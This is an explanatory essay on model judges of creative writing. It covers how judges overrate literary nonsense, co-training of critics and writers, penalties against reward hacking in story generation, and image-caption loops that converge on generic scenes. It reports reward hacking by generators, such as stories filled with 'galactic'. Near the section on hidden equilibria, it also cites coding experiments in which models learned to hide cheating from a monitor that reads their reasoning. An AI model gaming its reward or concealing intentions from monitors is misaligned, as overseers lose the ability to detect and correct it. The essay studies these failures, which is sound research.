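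The gap between the pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, since the pass rate can't go above 100 percent. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84 percent, which limited the gap to about 16 points, and the actual gap was less than 9. The same limit would apply to jokes if people marked each one as funny or not. Most captions in the New Yorker contest get low ratings even though people wrote them, so a model that writes jokes would probably produce many unfunny ones that its judge could wrongly pass.

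Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own solution before using the one it was grading. The judge then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer. This works because two correct solutions to an arithmetic problem must reach the same answer. A mismatch between the judge's own joke and the one it was grading would reveal nothing, because different jokes can be equally funny. A small share of true labels might also keep a judge accurate, but for jokes, people would have to supply them.

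## Literary prose and the taste of model judges

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, argued that the company had optimized the model to produce text that language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent. If he is right, drift from human taste has already reached a product that millions of people use. There is much better evidence for his claim that model judges overrate a certain kind of prose than for his claim that training taught GPT-5 to write it.

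### Rating nonsense out of ten

The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* describes Heilig's later experiment on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. He asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10, and repeated the tests many times.

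The most extreme versions make almost no sense. One begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash" and ends with photons whispering prayers. The models rated it highly, and Heilig found that they consistently gave nonsense higher ratings, even with reasoning switched on. Outside literature, adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower the models' assessment of it.

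Heilig measured those ratings, and from them he infers that such tastes can pass from one model to the next, because companies use models to judge each other's work during development. The effect persisted from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which is consistent with this explanation. But it would also persist if every version had learned from much the same human writing, in which a word like "eschaton" appears mostly in ambitious prose. A model could then overrate the nonsense without any judge having shaped its taste. Heilig also supplied the test phrases himself, so we can't tell from the ratings how GPT-5 came to write as it does.

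Older models had a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023), several models rated statements that sound deep but mean little. The average rating was 3.70 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, and most of the models' ratings were higher than people's. Prompts with worked examples fixed the problem in GPT-4 but not in the other models. The paper came out two years before GPT-5, so GPT-5's training can't have created the weakness, although it could have made it worse.

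The experiment also shows that a published test can quickly lose its value. After August 2025, Heilig noticed GPT describing some of his phrases as a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had taught it to recognize them. Newer models' training data might also include online text about the phrases. In either case, a low rating for an old phrase would be weak evidence of how the model rates new nonsense.

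His results are a reason to be cautious about other work that uses GPT-5 to judge literature, including the poetry experiment by Cai and colleagues.

### Do people have the same weakness?

Henry Shevlin, associate director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, agreed that nonsense can disrupt a model's judgment. But he told the news agency AFP that he wasn't sure people are so different, since almost all forms of intelligence have blind spots. The 2023 results partly support him. The models' ratings varied by kind of statement in the same pattern as people's, but were mostly higher.

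An anecdote from a literary prize supports the same view. In 2026, a panel chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty chose "The Serpent in the Grove" over 7,806 rivals as a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. New Statesman's *art against the machine* (2026) describes feeling certain within a few sentences that GPT had written the story. The newsletter essay *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* also leans toward AI authorship because so many of the story's metaphors make no sense, but it adds that people write incoherent metaphors too.

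AI authorship was alleged but not established. Granta, which published the story, consulted Claude and got the answer that AI was "almost certainly" involved. It kept the story online while the Commonwealth Foundation investigated. A model's answer is weak evidence of who wrote a story. Even a confirmed case would tell us little about the judges' usual taste unless we also knew how many AI-written entries they had rejected.

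The effect on co-training depends on how differently readers and model judges rate the same nonsense. If both rated it equally highly, a generator that wrote it would score well with both, and there would be no judge–human gap. The 2023 ratings suggest that models rate it more highly than people do, so a generator trained against such a judge could keep gaining reward after readers had tired of its writing.

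### Two model families as writers

Heilig's explanation depends on what training does to a model's taste, so a good test would compare the same model at different points in its training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) did this with two families of small, 7-billion-parameter open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They tested whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

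Both families have public copies from several stages of training. The base model can only continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and DPO trains it further on ranked pairs. OLMo-2 also goes through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At every stage, the model wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made.

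To measure predictability, Nik Khah and Bahreini gave each story to a language model one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and recorded how likely the model had thought each token was:

surprise score = average of −log(probability given to the token that came next)

If the model gives a story's four tokens probabilities of 50, 25, 10 and 2 percent, their surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91 nats, and the story's score is the average, 2.07. A more predictable story scores lower. The reading model must also be given the writing prompt first, because otherwise the opening words are very hard to predict and short texts look misleadingly original. When the researchers left the prompt out, a story containing only the word "Silence" scored 6.2.

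They used the score in two ways. For the outside view, they scored the stories with the other family's base model. For the family view, they took a story's score under the family's fully trained model and subtracted its score under the family's base model. A negative result means training made this kind of story more familiar to the family.

| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, outside view | OLMo-2, family view | Zephyr, outside view | Zephyr, family view |
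|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 | +0.434 | 2.105 | +0.243 |
| SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 7.7% lower | −0.581 | – | – |

The writing became more predictable. For Zephyr, the outside model gave the next token a typical probability (geometric mean) of about 12 percent in the base model's stories and 21 percent in those written after SFT.

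Nearly all of that change came from SFT, when the model was imitating examples and no judge was ranking its outputs. DPO made the stories slightly less predictable to the outside model but much more predictable to the family's own trained model. This looks a little like a private style, though some of it is the general manner of chatbots, which also made the stories more predictable to the other family's trained model. After Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted that shared part, about two-thirds of the change remained for OLMo-2 and a little under half for Zephyr.

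The family view exaggerates the difference between the first and last stages, because those two stages wrote some of the stories they scored, and models predict their own writing easily. OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories don't have this problem, and they still became more familiar from one stage to the next.

### The same models as judges

Each judge then compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers didn't ask for a written verdict. They ended the text at the point where the next token should be A or B and read the probability of each. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, then fitted this equation:

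probability of choosing story x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (difference in log length)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held equal. OLMo-2's base model had a b of −0.057 when asked which story was better. The stories in an average pair differed by 0.40 nats, so the more predictable one gained about 2.3 percentage points.

If training had made the judges favor predictable writing, b would have become clearly more negative. For OLMo-2, it went from −0.057 to −0.048 after SFT, −0.064 after DPO and −0.069 at the end. The total change amounts to about half a point on an average pair. Zephyr's b was +0.024 at the start, +0.023 after SFT and +0.076 after DPO. That suggests a shift toward less predictable stories, though none of the three values is clearly different from zero.

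Ten prompts are too few to rule out a small change, so Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated how large a shift toward predictable stories they could have missed. Their 95 percent upper bound is 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on pairs with an unusually large difference in predictability. A shift of 2.7 points would be enough to double OLMo-2's original preference. Even a small shift would matter if it happened in every round of a long loop.

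The design also makes the direction of the judges' preferences uncertain. Every pair compared stories from two different training stages, and stories from later stages are more predictable, so a preference for polished, late-stage writing is hard to distinguish from a preference for predictable writing. When the researchers controlled for training stage in a subset of longer stories, some of the preferences reversed. They claim only that they did not detect the predicted shift.

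Judges in both families did, however, become more inclined to choose the longer story when asked which was more creative. When asked which was better, Zephyr's judges also increasingly chose longer stories, while OLMo-2's increasingly chose shorter ones. A generator trained on these judgments of which story was better might learn to pad its stories with Zephyr's judges and trim them with OLMo-2's.

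These results weaken a simple version of Heilig's explanation, in which a model that learns to write in a certain style automatically learns to rate that style highly. They don't test co-training, because no writers were trained on a judge's verdicts. The same weights were used for writing and judging, so both roles did change together in a taste domain, but no judge read stories from its own model family. The main experiment also had no human ratings. The models in both families are small and old by current standards, and GPT-5 may behave differently.

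### When "creative" stops working as a question

Nik Khah and Bahreini checked whether each judge could distinguish a story from the same words in random order before relying on its choices. A judge passed if it chose the real story in at least 80 percent of 60 pairs.

| Judge | Chose the real story as "better" | Chose the real story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% |
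| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% |

Every judge passed when the question used "better", but every trained judge failed when it used "creative". Most of them tended to answer A, whichever story came first. Zephyr's SFT model instead chose the scrambled words 87 percent of the time. It put 99 percent of its probability on the two permitted answers, so it was following the answer format. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", regardless of quality.

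The other question was also flawed, because a coding error had produced the phrase "The more better response". The researchers corrected the grammar and repeated the check on the two SFT judges. Both passed again, at 95 and 97 percent.

This is the closest parallel to Heilig's nonsense in an experiment that follows models through training, and it makes his explanation seem less necessary. Zephyr's judge preferred word salad before any training on ranked pairs, and the preference vanished when one word in the question changed. Heilig asked about "literary quality", which could have the same effect as either word. Testing the same GPT models on his sentences with "better", "more creative" and "easier to understand" in place of "literary quality" would help show whether they favour the nonsense in general or only rate it highly as literature.

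Passing the check doesn't make a judge safe to train against. When the judges were asked to choose the better of two stories, one that answered the prompt and an intact one written for a different prompt, they chose the one that answered the prompt only 50 to 70 percent of the time. A generator trained against such a judge could probably ignore the prompt and lose little reward.

### Predictable stories may really be better

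A judge that prefers predictable writing isn't necessarily wrong. To separate predictability from quality, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of making pairs of stories by Zephyr's final model that were equally good and similar in length but differed in surprise. None of the three methods worked.

Zephyr was first asked for a story that it would give less than a 10 percent probability. It wrote about apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms. Measured with an outside model, these stories were no less predictable than ordinary ones.

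Next, they raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Surprise rose by 0.77 nats per token, but some stories stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that vanished centuries ago, and then a character asks why the map leaves the river out.

Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The difference was much smaller, at 0.18 nats. The researchers read the four most extreme pairs and scored the less predictable stories 4.5, 4, 2 and 1 out of 5 for coherence. In one of the weak stories, an inherited debt turns into a thriving business, and in another, a clock is first a neon display and then a metal ball.

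The two researchers compared eight pairs of stories from the last two methods without knowing which story was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs and also called it more creative in six. These results show why a low surprise score is a poor stand-in for dullness, though two readers' judgments of eight pairs, half of them chosen for being extreme, can't establish what people like. Larson's test for surprising replies had a similar problem.

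Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in a larger set of human ratings. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the surprise score. Readers tended to rate high-perplexity stories slightly lower, with correlations no stronger than −0.23. Readers may find very unpredictable text disjointed. Training a generator to be less predictable could therefore move it away from human taste, at least if the reward doesn't also protect coherence.

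### Readers and a model judge on the same stories

Tutone and colleagues' main experiment offers the most direct comparison between people and a model judge. It used 100 stories by people, from the WritingPrompts dataset, and 100 by five language models. Readers and a model judge rated the stories for creativity and ten related qualities without being told who had written them. The table gives average ratings for five of the 11 qualities.

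| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

The model judge rated AI stories higher on all 11 qualities, which Tutone and colleagues describe as a strong bias. But the readers also gave AI stories higher averages on ten of the 11, though only the differences for authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The readers rated human stories slightly higher on surprise, but that difference could be due to chance.

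The sizes of the differences are more informative than how many were significant. Averaged over all 11 qualities, the model judge rated the AI stories 0.40 points higher than the human stories, while the readers rated them 0.14 higher. So the judge exaggerated a preference that the readers may have had in a weaker form. For creativity, the AI stories' lead was almost the same with the judge (0.10) as with the readers (0.11). But the judge gave human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, so it couldn't have rated the AI stories more than 0.10 higher.

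The judge gave every AI story a perfect score for creativity and five other qualities. Under GRPO, a generator that started at the level of these five models would learn nothing from those identical ratings. Making the judge choose between two stories would force it to rank them, but readers might not agree with its choice.

The judge was also poor at ranking human stories by quality. Tutone and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. If there were no ties, 0.23 would mean that the judge and the readers put about 62 percent of story pairs in the same order. Disagreement among the readers would also lower these figures.

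Part of the mismatch may come from what the judge treated as creative. Readers' creativity ratings were most closely tied to qualities such as novelty, surprise and value, while the judge's were most closely tied to elaboration and not at all to surprise. A generator could probably raise its creativity score with this judge by adding detail, whereas Zephyr's SFT judge would have rewarded it for scrambling the words. The same word in a scoring prompt can therefore push generators in very different directions, depending on the judge.

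The judge's ratings also fell as perplexity rose, more steeply for originality and novelty than for creativity, so it tended to rate a story as more original when the words were easier for it to predict. This is consistent with the OLMo-2 and Zephyr results, which concern whether training strengthens such a preference. OLMo-2's base model already had a slight one. The correlation might also arise because AI stories are easier for a model to predict and the judge rates them higher for other reasons.

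Nobody knew who had written the stories, which matters because showing model judges an authorship label can change whether they appear to prefer human or AI work. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) tested how such labels affect judgments of passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and by GPT-4, and found that both people and models favored human writers. A judge in a training loop normally receives only the text, so blind ratings are the better guide to what a generator would learn.

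### Evidence in favor of model judges

Some results are more favorable to model judges. In *SAGE*, Wang and Zhou (2026) divided literary quality into cultural, emotional and philosophical dimensions and had a model reassess each story over several rounds. They used 50 canonical stories, 30 works of pulp fiction and 20 AI stories, and concluded that the method can help identify where AI fiction falls short. A more structured prompt may well produce better criticism than a single score. But the model's training data probably included the canonical stories and a lot of praise for them, so its scores could reflect their reputations. Scores on the three dimensions had correlations of about 0.65 to 0.68, so the dimensions overlap but aren't identical. These correlations don't show whether readers would agree with the scores.

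Human ratings aren't always a reliable standard either. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues found that both models and crowd workers struggled to identify poor answers in free-form text, though the models did better overall. Their texts weren't literary, and spotting a bad answer differs from enjoying a good story. Still, when a model and a hurried crowd worker disagree about whether a paragraph makes sense, the worker may have missed something.

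*Literary Language Mashup* (2026) compared model ratings of short stories and very short "microfictions" with those of human evaluators. Agreement stayed below 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, and the paper concludes that models can offer a useful first opinion on a text's editorial quality but can't replace human judges. This seems true of the field as a whole. An editor who uses a model to sort submissions can overrule it, but a generator in training is adjusted to raise the model's score even when that score is wrong.

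Experienced readers may also notice faults that ratings of single stories miss. *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* quotes one of the contest's judges, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who said of the best entries, "I am not upset to have spent my time reading them". He thought careful editing could make them worth rereading. He also discussed the suggestion that many of the stories were allegories about AI, a pattern none of the judges had expected or looked for. One such allegory might deserve a high score, but a model judge that scores each story separately could not detect that the generator was repeating the same kind of story.

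## Critics trained alongside writers

Some researchers train a judge and a generator together so that the judge stays up to date as the generator changes. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues both recommend this and warn against it. They argue that without outside information, the two may adapt to each other so closely that they settle on shortcuts instead of good work.

### Advice that a writer can follow

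In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) make a good case for training a critic and a generator together. Their critic reads a first draft and writes advice rather than giving scores, and the generator then revises the draft. Both models began as copies of Qwen3-8B.

Kim and colleagues first tested whether a larger critic gives more useful advice. When they replaced the 8-billion-parameter critic with one four times as large, a judge model rated the advice slightly higher, but the same small generator followed it less faithfully. For one martial-arts story, the small critic recommended adding a rival and a stronger mentor, and the generator made most of the changes. The large critic called for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue, and the generator carried out only isolated parts.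 The researchers concluded that a critic should learn to advise one particular generator.

The critic's reward depends on what the generator does with its advice. The critic writes four pieces of advice on the same draft, and the generator produces a revision from each. For each piece of advice, a larger frozen model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the prompt, draft, advice and revision. It checks whether the advice found a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether that aspect of the writing improved, and whether the result still fits the prompt. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. GRPO uses the four scores to make the critic more likely to write advice like the best piece and less likely to write advice like the worst.

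Next, the generator revises a new set of drafts using the updated critic's advice, and gpt-oss-120B compares each revision with its draft without seeing the advice. Each winning revision and its draft form a preference pair. DPO trains the generator on 2,000 of these pairs, which teaches it to write first drafts that resemble its revisions. The critic then trains again against the changed generator, and the cycle runs three times.

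The table gives the generator's scores on WritingBench and HelloBench, two writing benchmarks that use model judges. Each row gives the source of the advice used to create the generator's training pairs.

| Source of advice | WritingBench | HelloBench, open-ended questions | HelloBench, creative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.33 | 34.86 | 39.14 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 | 36.01 | 50.93 |
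| Critic rewarded for advice that looks good | 75.18 | 35.51 | 49.75 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 | 35.35 | 45.14 |
| Critic trained with the full score, in one stage | 75.96 | 36.48 | 53.78 |
| Critic and generator updated in turn, three rounds | 76.72 | 39.84 | 54.62 |

The critic's advice improves revisions. In a separate test without generator training, revisions scored 2.78 points higher than the first drafts when each draft received its own advice, but only 0.55 points higher when the researchers shuffled the advice among drafts. Asking for a second attempt without advice raised scores by 0.97 points.

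The benefit of co-training is smaller and harder to interpret. Of the 4.39-point rise on WritingBench, 3.63 points came from the one-stage version, and alternating the updates added the other 0.76. The alternating run updated the generator three times on its own recent drafts, while the one-stage run updated it once on the same number of pairs. No run updated the generator three times with an unchanged critic, so the extra 0.76 points may have little to do with the critic's continued learning.

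### The third model in the room

The critic and generator can't easily drift toward a standard of their own, because gpt-oss-120B supplies the critic's reward and chooses the generator's training pairs. If the generator began writing ornate endings and the critic began scoring them highly, training would reinforce this only if gpt-oss-120B also preferred such endings. This ties their training to a model's judgments rather than people's, and those judgments are imperfect, since gpt-oss-120B rewarded invented policies and fake refusals in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

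Kim and colleagues compared the judge's scores with those of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another company. The two models made the same top choice for 89.5 percent of prompts and agreed on 77.9 percent of the pairs that neither rated a tie. But the revisions came from Qwen3-8B as both writer and critic, apparently before training, so the comparison can't show whether the two judges still agreed about the writing that training produced.

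Agreement between models may also be poor evidence of agreement with experts. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, collected professional screenwriters' choices on more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each pair in both orders and kept the pairs on which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. Only about 1,400 remained, roughly a third, while random guessing would have kept a quarter. They then trained a judge that agreed with screenwriters on 68 percent of test pairs, and used it to train a story-writing model. Professional taste can therefore shape the reward directly, though this judge finished training before the writer started.

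In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three university students compared answers to 50 WritingBench prompts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, the co-trained generator beat the one-stage version on 36 prompts and lost on 5, with 8 ties and 1 prompt undecided. The one-stage version had beaten the original generator 42 to 3.

This is unusually direct evidence that co-training can please people, because both models learned, people rated the output, and much of that output was a matter of taste. But WritingBench also includes tasks that depend less on taste, such as a report on quantum computing and a comparison of two sets of earphones. The students chose the answer that better fulfilled the instruction, so their votes partly measure helpfulness. They also rated only finished systems, so their votes don't measure whether the gap between gpt-oss-120B and human readers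 grew from one round to the next.

### Can mathematics keep taste honest?

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. K2 uses one network as both generator and judge, but the judge also learns from tasks with checkable answers. For an open-ended request, such as a short story, K2 writes several answers and ranks them by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria express the company's general values, some are meant to block reward hacking, and staff write others for particular kinds of request. K2 sets the weight of each criterion unless Moonshot has made it mandatory.

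Moonshot first used preference data to train K2 as a judge. During reinforcement learning, K2 also attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, and Moonshot uses these attempts to keep updating the judge. An answer key can show, for example, that the judge preferred a wrong proof to a correct one. Moonshot argues that this grounds K2's more subjective judgments in verifiable data.

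Some skills probably transfer. A judge that has learned to check proofs line by line may be better at noticing that a story contradicts itself, a limerick has six lines or an answer ignores half of the request. *PhyCritic* (2026) offers related evidence from questions about the physical world. Its critic answers each question before judging other answers, and its judgments were more often right when its own answer was correct. Training strengthened this link, but the method needs correct answers to learn from, which limits its use on open-ended tasks.

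A simple formula shows what may not transfer. Suppose a judge scores every answer as

score = a × correctness + b × wordplay

where a and b are the weights it gives to each quality. If mathematical answers contain no wordplay, b has no effect on how the judge ranks them. Two judges with the same a and opposite values of b would agree about every proof and disagree about which of two puns was better. No amount of mathematics could show which judge shared an audience's sense of humor.

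Checkable tasks could even make the judge's taste worse. If correct solutions tend to be longer because they show more steps, the judge may learn to favor length and apply that preference to jokes. Moonshot caps answer length by task type, which should limit this bias, but other features of good technical writing could also carry over. K2's information about taste must come mainly from its original training, the preference data and the written criteria, none of which changes when readers tire of its stories.

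The finished K2 did well with both model and human judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark judged by a model, it had a win rate of 85.0 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for the next best model listed. In July 2025, after more than 3,000 votes, it ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them. Those votes covered requests of every kind, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Both results also reflect all of K2's training, so they can't isolate the effect of the self-judging.

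The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends learned judges from conversation to agents that write code, search the web and create things like documents. The judges now assess qualities such as the right level of detail and the "aesthetic quality of generated artifacts". To make reward hacking harder, Moonshot uses several alternative sets of criteria, so the generator can't adapt to just one. The description of these judges doesn't mention continued updates from checkable tasks. The model's listed benchmarks don't include creative writing, so its results don't show whether several sets of criteria protect taste better than one. Moonshot's methods may have changed again with its later, larger model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026).

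### Penalties that change as the writer learns

Another approach keeps a judge built from human choices and corrects its mistakes during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to write short stories. The judge was a frozen reward model that had learned from human preferences between stories. As an outside check, a separate model, GLM 5.2, scored 96 stories from each saved version of the generator on a standard set of writing criteria.

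With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the outside score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 after 200 training steps. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The generator's private reasoning had also become less varied, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning that named the prompts' source, a Reddit forum, rose from 1 to 59 percent.

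In a second run, GLM 5.2 also read 32 of the generator's recent stories every five steps and looked for flaws that the reward model seemed to favor. It could add one new flaw at a time to a list of penalties, and a smaller model checked every story against the list. The reward became

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A story with three listed flaws therefore lost 1.5 points. The program removed a penalty once none of the sampled stories triggered it.

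| Training | Best outside score | Average outside score, steps 150–200 | Final outside score | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The penalties raised the generator's final outside score by 5.7 points and also raised its peak score. The 15 penalties included garbled text, stakes that escalate to cosmic scale, sentimental epilogues, and villains who abandon their beliefs after one short speech. A penalty for excessive length entered the list at step 25, later dropped out, and returned at step 45, a small example of the cycling seen in adversarial networks.

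The two judges rank the two runs in opposite order. For two stories with the average scores in the table's last column, the Bradley–Terry formula implies readers would choose the one from the unpenalized run about 78 percent of the time, but GLM 5.2 scored the penalized run's stories higher. Baldo and colleagues treat the outside score as an estimate of true quality, which is reasonable when a generator uses the word "galactic" in nearly every story.

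But GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also gave the outside scores, so part of the improvement may come from the generator learning GLM 5.2's taste. In a parallel experiment on clinical counseling, the penalties also helped according to two other models. The researchers report neither such a check nor human ratings for the stories. Some penalties are also debatable, such as those for stories that embed official documents or system logs and for final twists that reveal hidden heroism. Many readers enjoy both, and the reward model may have favored them because the people who supplied its training data did. Penalizing twist endings could therefore move the generator away from those people's taste.

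In the counseling experiment, Baldo and colleagues also tested whether retraining the reward model would remove the need for penalties. They added about 15,000 new pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples. In each new pair, the winning reply triggered no penalties and the losing reply triggered at least one. The generator still learned to exploit the retrained model, mostly in different ways. The reward model's accuracy on the test set, 78.5 percent before retraining and 78.6 percent after, did not predict this exploitation.

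### Looking for a hidden equilibrium

Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and generator could converge on a "newly obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking", in which harder-to-see tricks replace the old ones. They cite URPO, a system in which rewards generated by the model itself often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data. They also describe coding experiments in which a monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. Once the reward depended on the monitor, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating. These experiments are good evidence that a generator can hide a flaw, but they don't show a generator and a judge settling on a shared taste.

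Researchers could look for such an equilibrium in story writing by waiting until the generator and judge had mostly stopped changing, then comparing the generator's early and late stories. The original judge, the updated judge and a group of readers would rate both sets. The table shows how to interpret some possible results. "Up" means that the late stories received higher ratings.

| Original judge | Updated judge | Readers | Likely explanation |
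|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Up | Down | The pair has moved to a standard that readers don't share |
| Up | Up | Down | The generator is exploiting a flaw that updating did not fix |
| Down | Up | Up | The updated judge has learned something about readers' taste |
| Up | Down | Down | The updated judge has caught a flaw that the original missed |

The first two rows would both fit the survey's warning, but only the first would show that co-training had changed the standard itself. None of the experiments described here reports all of these ratings. In the most relevant human result, from Kim and colleagues, readers preferred the co-trained generator. That is encouraging, but three rounds may be too few to reach an equilibrium. Baldo and colleagues' outside scores also peaked before they fell, so an early success can't rule out a later decline.

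*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software engineering paper, comes closest to a repeated check. In it, a model compares its own attempts at programming tasks, including pairs in which both attempts pass every test. Choosing between two working solutions is a little like a matter of taste, because the tests can't settle it. Every 10 training steps, the researchers compared the model's verdicts with Kimi K2.5's on 200 pairs. Agreement generally stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it fell somewhat in the later part of training, even as the model's programming improved. The decline could be an early sign of drift, or the model could have been becoming a better judge than K2.5. Only human ratings could distinguish these explanations.

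Such a test also needs a second run with a frozen judge, to check whether changes in the judge caused the problem. In *RLVP* (2026), a model criticized its own work on agent tasks. The critic caught every rule violation but was useless as a training reward. A frozen copy failed in the same way, which suggests that changes in the critic were not the cause. The researchers traced the failure to false alarms, which the critic raised about 6 percent of the time.

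Readers who see only one story at a time could also miss a hidden equilibrium, because they can't tell from a single story that the generator keeps returning to the same theme. Kim and colleagues' students judged one prompt at a time, so their votes can't reveal this repetition. A better test would be to have each reader rate 20 stories from the same generator as a collection.

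## Image loops and aesthetic scores

Repetition across a generator's output is easier to see in pictures than in stories, because a viewer can look at a hundred pictures at once. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) laid out the final pictures from 100 runs of an image loop side by side. The runs started from very different prompts, but the same few scenes kept appearing.

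### Pictures and captions in a loop

In each round, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a text prompt. LLaVA, a model that takes images as input, then described the picture in at most 50 words, and that description became the next prompt. Hintze and colleagues ran 100 starting prompts at each of seven temperature settings, which control how random LLaVA's word choice is. This gave 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

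One run began with a prime minister studying documents about a fragile peace deal. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night or palatial interiors. The researchers sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups and called the results "visual elevator music".

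The descriptions quickly moved away from the starting prompts, and after about 20 rounds they changed by a steady amount each round. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found that a similar loop settled even faster, with consecutive images mostly very alike from the second round onward. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the images became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to another generic motif several hundred rounds later.

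Raising the temperature made each step larger, but the runs still ended in the same motifs at all seven settings. Hintze and colleagues also tried every combination of four image generators and four describing models, with 40 runs for each. The pictures again ended in clusters of similar scenes, which varied slightly between combinations. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the descriptions changed per round, and the choice of image generator for 0.2 percent.

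The figure of 12 motifs is approximate. The same sorting method produced about 15 to 20 groups for most individual temperatures but only 12 when the researchers pooled all the runs, and a pool can't contain fewer motifs than one of its parts. The researchers also instructed LLaVA to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which may have shaped the motifs, for example by encouraging stormy skies.

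The loop shows that both models tend toward the same defaults, which Hintze attributes largely to the kinds of pictures people take and put online. The models couldn't have learned a taste from each other, because no weights changed during the runs and LLaVA described the pictures without scoring them. Nobody rated the pictures either, so we don't know whether people would like the lighthouses less than the scenes they replaced. The loop is still a useful baseline, because a co-trained pair that ended up making lighthouses might have had that tendency before co-training began.

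### Training on an aesthetic score

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues used LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, as a judge. They rewarded the generator when LLaVA's description of a picture matched the original prompt. Pictures for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" became more faithful, but they also became more like cartoons, though the prompts hadn't asked for that. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture. For example, one picture showed eight turtles with "sixx ttutttas" written above them.

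Their experiment with an aesthetic score is more relevant to human taste. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps, 50 in this case. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization, treats each step as a decision. The judge scores only the finished picture, and training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely.

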